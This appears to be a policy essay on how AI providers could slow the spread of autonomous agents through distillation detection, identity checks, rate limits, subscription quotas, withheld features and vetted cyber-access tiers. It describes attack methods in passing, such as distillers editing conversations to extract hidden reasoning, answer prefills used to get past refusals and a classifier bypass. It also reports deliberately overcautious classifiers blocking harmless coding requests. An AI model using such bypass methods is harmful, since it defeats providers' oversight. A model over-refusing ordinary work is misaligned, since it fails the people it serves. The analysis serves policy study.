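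The new terms also changed what Google has to detect. Other harnesses may now use Antigravity's harness as a subagent, provided they leave it unmodified. Google still bans tools that use an Antigravity login to reach the model directly, and it bans account sharing. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Code terms let other companies' platforms host an unmodified copy of Claude Code if each user signs in separately. Both companies want their own software to make the calls because it gives them telemetry and control over usage. An outside agent directing that software can be as autonomous as its builder likes.

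### Detecting distillation

Providers have gone furthest with detection when a rival might be copying their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed three campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

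That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy coding agent can exceed in a day. The individual prompts could also look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. It became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

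Anthropic therefore had to look across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic traced Moonshot's accounts through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked the largest campaign to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

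These methods work only partly for detecting new kinds of agents. A popular harness also sends nearly identical prompts from thousands of accounts, so repetition alone is weak evidence. Shared payment methods and synchronized timing are stronger evidence, but they show that one organisation is behind many accounts, and an honest builder can run a risky new agent from a single account. The campaigns targeted coding, tool use and other agentic skills, but they were detected through their coordination rather than their autonomy.

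Some of Anthropic's attributions also relied partly on industry partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms, and it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a wider mechanism for exchanging information on threats. The forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In principle, providers could use such a mechanism to warn each other about a dangerous agent that had moved from one model to another.

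The campaigns continued after they were exposed. In September the US agencies named six Chinese companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, described an effort, under way by the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

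Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported better results in October, with early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Much of this reduction seems to have come from restricting what the model reveals. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) credited safeguards that limit access to Claude's reasoning. A provider that withholds information from all users doesn't have to identify distillers' accounts to do so, although it still has to recognise distillers to measure how much they collect.

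### Identity checks and agent identifiers

A provider can avoid some of this investigation by asking builders who they are. OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API in April 2025. To get access to certain advanced models and features, a person submits a government-issued ID on the organisation's behalf. At launch, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to replace a banned account.

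Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups after the distillation campaigns, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. If universities vetted researchers, as Longpre and colleagues suggested, they would therefore have to be fairly strict.

Verification shows the provider who opened an account but not what the account's agents do, and a verified company may still build something reckless. It can also mislead the provider if someone else is using a stolen key. Verification helps with pacing mainly because it gives the provider someone to question and makes a ban harder to evade.

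Much of the public discussion of bot detection is about how websites recognise the agents that visit them, which is a separate problem from detection by model providers. An online shop can see the browser, the address it connects from, the clicks and the purchase, but generally not the model or its instructions. The model's provider has the instructions and the model's output, but may never learn whether the purchase went through. The shop can block the agent only from its own site, whereas the provider can stop it from using the model anywhere.

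Agent identifiers could connect these two views. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines three ways to make agents easier to oversee: identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. A companion paper by Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an ID that anyone dealing with that instance could use to look up information about it.

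If a harness also attached the ID to each of its API requests, the provider could link requests that Anthropic had to study one at a time. A shop that received a fraudulent order could report the ID, and the provider could find the session that produced the order. This would give the provider evidence of what the agent did in the world, which its own logs mostly lack.

A builder with something to hide won't volunteer an ID for its agent. Identifiers could still work if enough websites and businesses refused to deal with agents without them, since honest builders would then have a reason to adopt them and the remaining unidentified traffic would deserve more suspicion. But an ID that links all of an agent's actions also links much of what its user does, so somebody would have to decide who may see those records.

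## Rate limits, quotas and prices

A provider can slow down an agent without identifying it. It can cap how much any account uses in a minute, a week or a month, or charge enough that people use less. These levers only require the provider to measure usage, which it already does for billing.

### Limits on metered access

A rate limit caps what an account can do in a short period. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three for each model: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. A request that exceeds any of them fails, and the error usually gives the number of seconds to wait before retrying. Google limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. Anthropic's limits apply to a whole organisation and Google's to a project, so a builder can't raise them by creating more API keys.

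Providers also cap spending. Anthropic sorts its customers into tiers, each with a monthly cap. An organisation that reaches the cap loses access until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to raise it sooner. Google also limits spending over any ten minutes, to $10 in its lowest paid tier and $200 in the two above. These are Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
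|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Customers who need more than the Scale tier allows negotiate their own limits. The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 has tighter limits, with 500,000 input tokens a minute in the Start tier.

### The token bucket and a fleet of agents

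Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a *token bucket*, a standard method in computer networking. The bucket holds permissions to use something, in this case the model's tokens. It can hold at most *B* of them and refills at a steady rate *r*. Each request takes out what it uses, and a request fails if the bucket holds too little. Over any period *t*, a builder can start with at most *B* in the bucket and gain at most *rt* more, so

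tokens used in time *t* ≤ *B* + *rt*.

The bucket's capacity, *B*, therefore limits the size of a burst, while the refill rate, *r*, limits use over the long run. Suppose *r* is 2,000,000 tokens a minute and *B* is 2,000,000 tokens. Starting with a full bucket, the builder could use 4,000,000 tokens in one minute but at most 122,000,000 in an hour, less than 2% more than the refill alone. *B* can also be much smaller than a minute's allowance. For example, Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

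For agents that run for hours, *r* determines how many a builder can run at once. Suppose each agent sends 40,000 input tokens per step, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest tool result. If *r* is 2,000,000 input tokens a minute, the builder gets 50 steps a minute, enough for ten agents taking five steps a minute each. In general, if each step uses *c* input tokens and each agent takes *k* steps a minute, the builder can run at most *r*/(*ck*) agents.

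A builder who runs only one of these agents uses a tenth of the limit and may never notice it. The limit caps how many agents a builder can run at once, but it does little to restrict what each one does. An agent can still work all night and hold the password to a bank account. To hold a single agent to one step a minute, the provider would have to cut the limit to 40,000 tokens a minute, and it would have to do so for every account unless it knew which ones ran such agents.

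In 2026, Anthropic raised the limit in its lowest tier from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute, according to MindStudio's *Claude API Token Limits Just Jumped 10x*. The limit in its highest standard tier rose from 2,000,000 to 10,000,000. Third parties were running more agents by then, so a provider using rate limits to control the pace of agent deployment would have had a reason to keep the limits low. The large increase makes more sense if the limits mainly reflect available computing power.

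The published numbers also understate what an agent can use. An agent resends most of its conversation at every step, and the provider can store and reuse the processed text (prompt caching). Since Anthropic introduced cache-aware limits with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tokens read from the cache have not counted toward the input limit. If 80% of each step comes from the cache, only 8,000 of the 40,000 tokens count. The same limit then allows 250 steps a minute, or 50 agents, as long as the average step produces no more than 1,600 output tokens. The exemption helps long-running agents most because their requests repeat the most text.

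The monthly spending cap often limits a new builder more than the rate limits do. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, according to *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A Start-tier builder who used all 400,000 output tokens every minute would spend $8 a minute on output alone and reach the $500 cap in just over an hour. A Scale-tier builder who used that tier's full output allowance would reach that tier's cap in about three and a half days.

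Customers can also pay to make an individual agent faster. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

### How a builder gets a higher limit

Google moves a project to its second paid tier once the builder has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. The third tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. These upgrades are normally automatic, though Google can refuse one after a review. Google Cloud bases throughput on an organisation's spending over the previous 30 days. Anthropic sets limits according to usage history and account standing, and may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower limits.

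Google's waiting periods start when an account first pays, not when an agent launches. They resemble pacing a little, because they delay a large deployment even if the builder has plenty of money. But an established customer can run an entirely new kind of agent at its full quota on the first day. A new customer has to wait or ask for an increase, even for an ordinary refund agent.

Both companies say their limits are mainly meant to manage capacity, keep access fair and prevent abuse, and they also want to protect customers from accidental bills. Preventing abuse is partly a matter of safety. Low starting limits make a replacement account less useful to someone the provider has banned, and they force a company that wants to copy a model to open many accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic exposed used about 24,000 accounts, which suggests that the limits were inconvenient but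 that a determined organisation could get round them.

Google sets tighter rate limits for experimental and preview models. This comes closer to caution about new technology, but the limits depend on whether the model is new, so they apply equally to a familiar agent running on a new model. Neither company mentions an agent's autonomy or novelty when explaining its rate limits.

OpenAI's old cap on the length of GPT-3's outputs had a much clearer safety purpose. It restricted what one request could produce, not how many requests a customer could send. An equivalent for agents would cap the number of steps in one session. To enforce it, the provider would have to know which requests belonged to the same session, and Anthropic could not reliably tell this on its public API.

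Anthropic lets organisations set lower limits for their own workspaces and a lower spending cap for themselves. Builders could use these to contain an agent that gets stuck in a loop, but the settings are optional.

### Anthropic's subscriptions and outside agents

On a flat monthly plan, heavy use doesn't raise the bill, so the provider uses quotas to limit it. Claude subscriptions already had a limit that reset every five hours when Anthropic announced weekly limits on July 28, 2025. *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs* (tankenmate, 2025) reproduces the email to subscribers, in which Anthropic said the new limits would start on August 28 and affect less than 5% of users. Anthropic blamed account sharing, resale and people who ran Claude around the clock in the background. One customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan, according to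 an Anthropic post quoted by Willison (2025).

The weekly limits restrained continuous agents far more directly than a per-minute limit does. Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 24 to 40 hours of Claude Opus 4 a week. One agent running nonstop on that model would exhaust this allowance in less than two days. The limits also applied to Anthropic's own Claude Code. Subscribers could keep an agent running beyond the limits by paying API rates, so the limits restricted only how long it could run at the flat price.

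In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that posed as Claude Code. On April 4 it also stopped covering usage through OpenClaw under Claude subscriptions, and it planned to extend the change to all other outside harnesses within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Subscribers could still connect these tools if they bought extra usage or supplied an API key. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers who used its own products and its API.

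Anthropic softened the change with refunds, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage and a one-time credit equal to a month's fee. Subscribers could spend the credit in third-party products as well as in Claude, according to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*.

The Next Web reported that a single OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of the model in a day at API prices, and that some users faced costs 10 to 50 times higher than before. The daily figure must describe very heavy use, because the article also estimated that a task costs $0.50 to $2.00, and at that rate even $1,000 would pay for at least 500 tasks.

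On May 13 Anthropic announced that plans would cover outside harnesses again from June 15, but through a separate monthly credit. The credit would equal the price of the plan ($20 for Pro, $100 or $200 for the two Max plans), according to Zed (2026), a company that makes a code editor. Once the credit ran out, users would pay API rates or wait for the next month. Zed estimated that subscriptions had been giving agent users 15 to 30 times as much usage as the same money bought at API rates. By that estimate, a heavy user on the $200 plan had been getting $3,000 to $6,000 of usage a month, which the credit would have cut to $200. Zed had some reason to stress the loss, since its customers ran Claude in its editor, but Anthropic's own example from 2025 was even more extreme.

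The credit never took effect because Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to start. Anthropic said in its notice that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits. That effectively reversed the April change, although Anthropic didn't describe it as a reversal in the notice.

On October 7 Anthropic introduced a different credit. Its more expensive individual plans now include $100 or $200 of API usage a month, Team plans include up to $500, and Pro plans include none. The $100 and $200 amounts match what Anthropic planned in May for the same plans, but this credit is added to the subscription limits instead of replacing part of them. As 新智元 explained, subscribers can spend it in any third-party tool that accepts an API key, but not in interactive sessions of Claude Code.

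The October notice confirms that ordinary limits still cover the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, when a subscriber signs in with a Claude plan. It doesn't mention third-party apps, so it's less certain which rules now apply to a subscriber who connects OpenClaw directly.

Over these six months, Anthropic repeatedly changed who paid for outside agents and how much. None of the changes depended on what the agents did. An OpenClaw user who switched to an API key on April 4 could run the same agent that afternoon, with the same memory and access to a computer.

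### Capacity or favouritism

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the April change but only delayed it by a week. Steinberger was not a neutral critic, since he was working for OpenAI by then.

His charge has some support in what Anthropic did next. On May 13, the day it announced the separate credit for outside agents, it raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) says the increase applied to no other product and ran until August 19. The increase is hard to explain if Anthropic simply had too little computing power for the agents its subscribers already ran.

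Zed also noticed that the May plan could treat the same job on the same model differently, depending on how a subscriber used Claude Code in Zed's editor. Usage through Anthropic's official Claude Code program, run in a terminal inside the editor, would have stayed under the ordinary limits. Usage would have come out of the credit if the subscriber connected Claude Code through the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard for linking editors and agents.

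Anthropic has a reasonable case, however. A flat plan is affordable only if most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused. People do this because they sleep and do other things, but an agent can use the whole allowance every week. Outside tools can therefore raise Anthropic's costs even when every subscriber has the same limits in any client. They can also cost more to serve for the same work if they make poor use of the cache. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reported that Cherny had contributed improvements to OpenClaw's caching, which would lower costs for users who moved to the API. Steinberger credited him with reducing the impact of the cutoff.

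Limited computing capacity explains why Anthropic wanted to restrain agents that run all day. It does not explain as well why the price should depend on whose software sent the request, since Claude Code can run all day too. Anthropic probably wanted both to save computing power and to keep subscribers in its own tools. Whatever the motive, the restriction would have been equally strict for harmless and dangerous agents.

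### The lawsuit over usage claims

Quotas have also led to a proposed class action against Anthropic. On June 14, 2026, the day before the pause, Karl Kahn sued over the claim that the two Max plans gave "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. The multipliers applied to each five-hour session but not to a full week. Kahn calculated from estimates in Anthropic's emails that the 5x plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage of Claude Sonnet 4, and the 20x plan gave 6 times.

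Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the advertising "plausibly misleading" in an *Order on Motion to Dismiss* issued on November 6. The ruling lets the case go ahead, but the plaintiffs have yet to prove it. The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation survived. Tse dismissed some others and gave the plaintiffs a chance to amend them.

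Although the case concerns advertising and not third-party agents, Tse also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of billing periods, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. If that part of the ruling stands, a provider may be able to cut a paying subscriber's quota quickly, as long as it has described the plan accurately. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* reserves the company's right to add weekly or monthly caps, or caps on particular models and features, at its discretion.

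Anthropic has since dropped the multipliers from the plans' names. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), the two plans became Max and Ultra at the end of October, with the same prices and weekly limits, and Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for most existing Ultra subscribers. The exemption is for verified accounts and lets subscribers use an agent much more in a single day, though they will then use up their weekly allowance sooner.

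### Can a price be a safety measure?

Prices could slow the spread of a new kind of agent even if a provider sets them for other reasons. OpenClaw began as Steinberger's side project, and hobbyists and people working alone made up much of its early following. According to The Next Web, they were also the most exposed to the April price increase. They rarely have a security team, so a price that discourages them may prevent some accidents. Such a price also reduces the number of agents running at once and can make bulk spam unprofitable, since each message earns little.

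A price can drive out harmless agents before riskier ones, because it mainly deters operators who gain little from a task or have little money. Suppose a task costs $1. Someone whose agent sorts receipts may give up because the job isn't worth a dollar. A fraudster who makes $50 from one success in every 20 attempts pays $20 for those attempts and keeps $30. A well-funded startup barely notices the cost, even if its agent is untested and more powerful than anything a hobbyist would build.

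Anthropic charges separately for its strongest models. When a promotion ended on July 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5 moved to pay-as-you-go credits for Pro subscribers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, 2026). Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly limits on Fable. If Fable makes an agent more dangerous, this pricing keeps some people from running such an agent, but any of them can get access by paying more.

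Prices would work better as a safety measure if they depended on risk, as insurance premiums do. A provider could charge more for agents that nobody had reviewed, or give larger quotas to builders who had tested their agents and shown that a person could stop them. Builders would then have a financial reason to do the testing. The tiers at Anthropic and Google instead depend on spending, usage history and account standing. To set prices by risk, a provider would need to know what each agent does, which it often doesn't.

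Rate limits may be more useful in an emergency. If a dangerous kind of agent were spreading quickly and the provider couldn't yet recognise it, the provider could slow every agent on its model by cutting all customers' limits. This would also slow every hospital, bank and software company that relied on the model, so it would be hard to keep up for long.

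## Choosing which models and features the API offers

Quotas and prices affect how much of a model a builder can use. The provider also decides which models the API offers, which requests those models will answer, and how many ready-made agent components it supplies. If the provider withholds something, the builder is slowed down only if their own harness can't replace it.

### Features that save builders work

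Structured tool calls are the most basic of these features. The builder supplies a schema, and the model returns a call that fits it. Without this feature, the builder has to describe the format in the prompt and write a parser to find the command in the model's text. Some calls will then be malformed. If 5% of them are, an agent that makes 20 calls will avoid errors only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But the harness can detect a malformed call and prompt the model again. With one retry per call, the success rate rises to about 95%.

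Retries work here because the harness can detect the error. But a call that refunds the wrong order may be well formed, so a parser won't catch it. Avoiding that mistake depends on the model's judgement, which the builder can't easily replace.

Computer use depends on both the model and the harness. The model looks at a screenshot and outputs a click or some typing, which the harness carries out. A builder without the official tool can define a "click" command or send the model a web page's text, but can't supply the model's ability to find the right button. Anthropic reported that its earlier models struggled to play *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that gave them extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone with a minimal harness. Removing the computer-use tool from the API would therefore do little to stop builders if they could still send screenshots to a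 model this capable.

Server-side memory stores conversations or notes on the provider's machines between requests. A builder can instead keep the same notes in a file and send them to the model when needed. When Anthropic gave its models the same simple file-based memory in the card game *Slay the Spire*, the memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

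Background runs let a builder submit a long job and collect the result later, which a queue on the builder's own server can also do. A hosted agent saves more work, because the provider runs the whole agent loop and often the computer where the tools run. Without a hosted agent, a small company has to maintain a harness, though it can start from a free one such as OpenCode.

### What providers hide or remove

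Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Since releasing o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, OpenAI has hidden the full text and shown summaries instead. The builder loses a record that could help explain why an agent refunded the wrong customer. The builder can prompt the model to justify each step, but the model writes that justification separately, and it may not match the reasoning behind the action.

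The full reasoning is also valuable to anyone distilling the model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, distillers had been extracting Claude's thinking by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the thinking in place. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this and planned to extend the change to everyone with later models. Harnesses that aren't used for distillation sometimes edit conversations too, for instance to cut a long tool result, and may have to forgo the edit or lose the thinking. Anthropic expected the change to affect only a few customers' custom integrations.

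Token probabilities show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. A builder can use them to estimate the model's uncertainty and send doubtful cases to a person. If the API doesn't provide them, the builder can run the same prompt several times and count the answers, but this costs more and gives a rougher estimate. Providers have a security reason to be careful with this feature, because in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities and another API setting to recover part of the weights of some closed OpenAI models.

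Some APIs let the builder write the first words of the model's answer. Starting it with an opening bracket encourages the model to produce structured data, but starting it with "Sure, here is how" can help an attacker get past a refusal. Anthropic removed this option in Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. Structured outputs cover most of the legitimate uses, so the removal probably hinders attackers more than builders.

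### Auto-GPT

A missing API feature does not always prevent developers from building an agent. On March 30, 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent that let OpenAI's models pursue a goal over many steps. OpenAI did not introduce structured tool calls until June 13.

Auto-GPT worked without these API features. Its prompt listed commands, such as searching the web, writing a file or starting another agent, and required the model to reply in a fixed format with its thoughts and one command. The program parsed the reply, ran the command, added the result to the conversation and prompted the model for the next step. If a reply broke the format, the program tried to repair it and could use the model to help. It kept its memory in a local file or an outside database. By default the user approved each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that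 check.

The API's lack of tool calls didn't prevent agents from spreading. This is an imperfect test of withholding features, because OpenAI had not held back tool calls to delay agents. A provider that wanted to stop Auto-GPT could also have blocked its distinctive prompt, though users could have reworded it.

The models' limited abilities held Auto-GPT back much more. It often got stuck in loops or strayed from its goal while issuing valid commands. Access to GPT-4 through the API had a waitlist until July 2023, so many people ran Auto-GPT on the weaker GPT-3.5. Although an enthusiast could write a parser in a few days, nobody could write a harness that made GPT-3.5 as capable as GPT-4.

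Withholding a capability is thus a much stronger lever than withholding a convenience, but the provider can't fully control capability either. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) observed that sophisticated harnesses were drawing stronger cyber capabilities from existing models by using more computing power per task. A model that looks safe to release may therefore become more dangerous when somebody writes a better harness for it.

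### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from wide release because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous. Only about 40 organisations were getting access at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They joined through Project Glasswing, a program for defenders of critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give them time to fix flaws before attackers got models of similar strength.

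Anthropic later gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to the model. It still would not make the model generally available, because it had not developed strong enough safeguards and knew of no other company that had.

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that restricted certain subjects. It released Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners, and planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions.

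The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 fit most of the definition of pacing, because ordinary customers could not buy access and Anthropic lifted the restriction when it judged its safeguards ready. But Anthropic was delaying a model with dangerous skills rather than a kind of agent. It advertised that Fable 5 could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model, and none of the safeguards it announced limited how long an agent could run.

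When Anthropic added the classifiers, it also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on these models, including traffic through cloud hosts. It wanted the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train new models on it. The change mattered to organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations.

Anthropic has since relaxed this rule. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible customers keep zero retention until it finished Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic's automated monitoring continues under this system, as the technology outlet The Stack pointed out, but the customer does any human review by default. This should work well for a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it is weaker when the builder's own product is the problem.

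Anthropic has kept the two-part arrangement, apart from a suspension of both models in June. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetting rather than price separates their customers.

### Restricting a subject without restricting autonomy

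At launch, Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and the user was told about the switch. Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines. The model finished in a day what Stripe thought would have taken a team over two months. The classifiers restrict requests by subject, however independently the agent works, so this job was unlikely to trigger them. They would flag a single request for a working cyberattack, but even then the agent's loop could continue, with the weaker model supplying that step.

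Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers overcautious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

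This caution can block harmless requests. Even before Fable 5, Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described asking Claude Code about new settings in the version-control program Git and getting an error about cyber restrictions. In June Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including weaker models such as its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

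Anthropic narrowed its cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1. Users may now look for vulnerabilities with the model, but Anthropic still redirects requests to develop exploits. The company expected the safeguards to interrupt Claude Code sessions about 60% less often.

Classifiers can still burden long-running agents by accident. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *q* of an agent's steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* steps is

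1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q*, the chance of a false flag at each step, is 0.1%, an agent that takes 20 steps has a 2% chance of at least one false flag, and one that takes 500 steps has a 39% chance. In practice the errors cluster around certain subjects, so an agent that sorts receipts may never trigger one while a security agent triggers dozens. Falling back to another model makes each error less disruptive, since a block might end the job.

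A provider could train a classifier to detect autonomy itself, such as an agent starting other agents or giving itself new goals. The provider would first need a rule against such behaviour, which none of the three companies has, and a way to link requests from the same job.

### Access for verified users

OpenAI has tried to make its strongest cyber tools available to many more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a separate route for organisations. In April it began expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted to base access on objective criteria because it did not think a company should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves". But it warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits, especially on third-party platforms where it had less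 information about who was using the tools and why.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request differed across three levels of access. Asked to write an exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also attacked a live address. Even for approved defenders, safeguards still blocked activities such as stealing credentials and deploying malware.

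GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more capable. By November OpenAI was also restricting access to greater capability. GPT-6 Cyber outperformed the company's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

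OpenAI now divides access through its Daybreak program. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, and Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers. In early December, it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, to qualifying customers of its API, its coding agent Codex and Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI had not given a date or price for full release, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026).

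OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company also trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This training addresses how the agent behaves when nobody is watching, which an identity check can't do.

Google has a similar program, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on October 6, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers that security teams could apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms:

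| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

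Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access. All three tiers include Mythos models, and all forbid extortion and the mass destruction of data.

The program is stricter with companies that build products or services for customers. Approval normally covers only security work on an organisation's own systems, and these companies need separate permission for each product or service. They can apply to run a service in which their staff use Claude and review the results before customers see them, or to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

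As in OpenAI's old review of GPT-3 applications, the builder has to wait for approval before launch, though the target wait is only about a week. But Anthropic's main concern is who can steer the model, so the rules can be easier on a more autonomous product. An agent that patches a customer's software without taking instructions could qualify, while a chatbot that acts only when a customer asks would not.

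These schemes also let providers influence which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. The concern is greater where the provider sells a rival product. Anthropic's own vulnerability scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos, while an outside company needs Anthropic's approval to sell a scanner that runs on the same model. OpenAI's objective criteria would reduce this problem only if outsiders could check how the company applied them.

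### Hosted agents as a source of oversight

Providers can also gain control by offering builders more features, such as a hosted service for running agents. If outside builders used it, the provider could follow whole sessions, as Anthropic already can in Claude Code, and see what happened when tools ran on its machines. It could also limit the number of steps an agent takes or require a person's approval before a payment.

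Anthropic makes a related argument about cybersecurity, that a model is most dangerous when users can prompt it directly and much less dangerous when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Claude Security follows this principle. A customer chooses code to scan, Mythos looks for flaws, and the customer gets a list of findings with suggested fixes. A person has to approve each patch, and using the scanner doesn't give the customer access to Mythos anywhere else.

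An official development kit, such as the Claude Agent SDK, gives the provider less oversight because the agent usually runs on the builder's machine. The provider can set cautious defaults and recognise the kit's usual requests, but a builder can change the code. A kit therefore helps most with builders who would accept reasonable safeguards anyway.

One objection to provider-hosted agent services is that they speed up the building of agents. They let people with little experience launch agents they could not have built or maintained themselves, and they make builders more dependent on one provider's features. The provider also earns more when agents use more tokens, so its enthusiasm for hosting isn't good evidence that hosting is safer. Builders with something to hide can also keep using a private harness.

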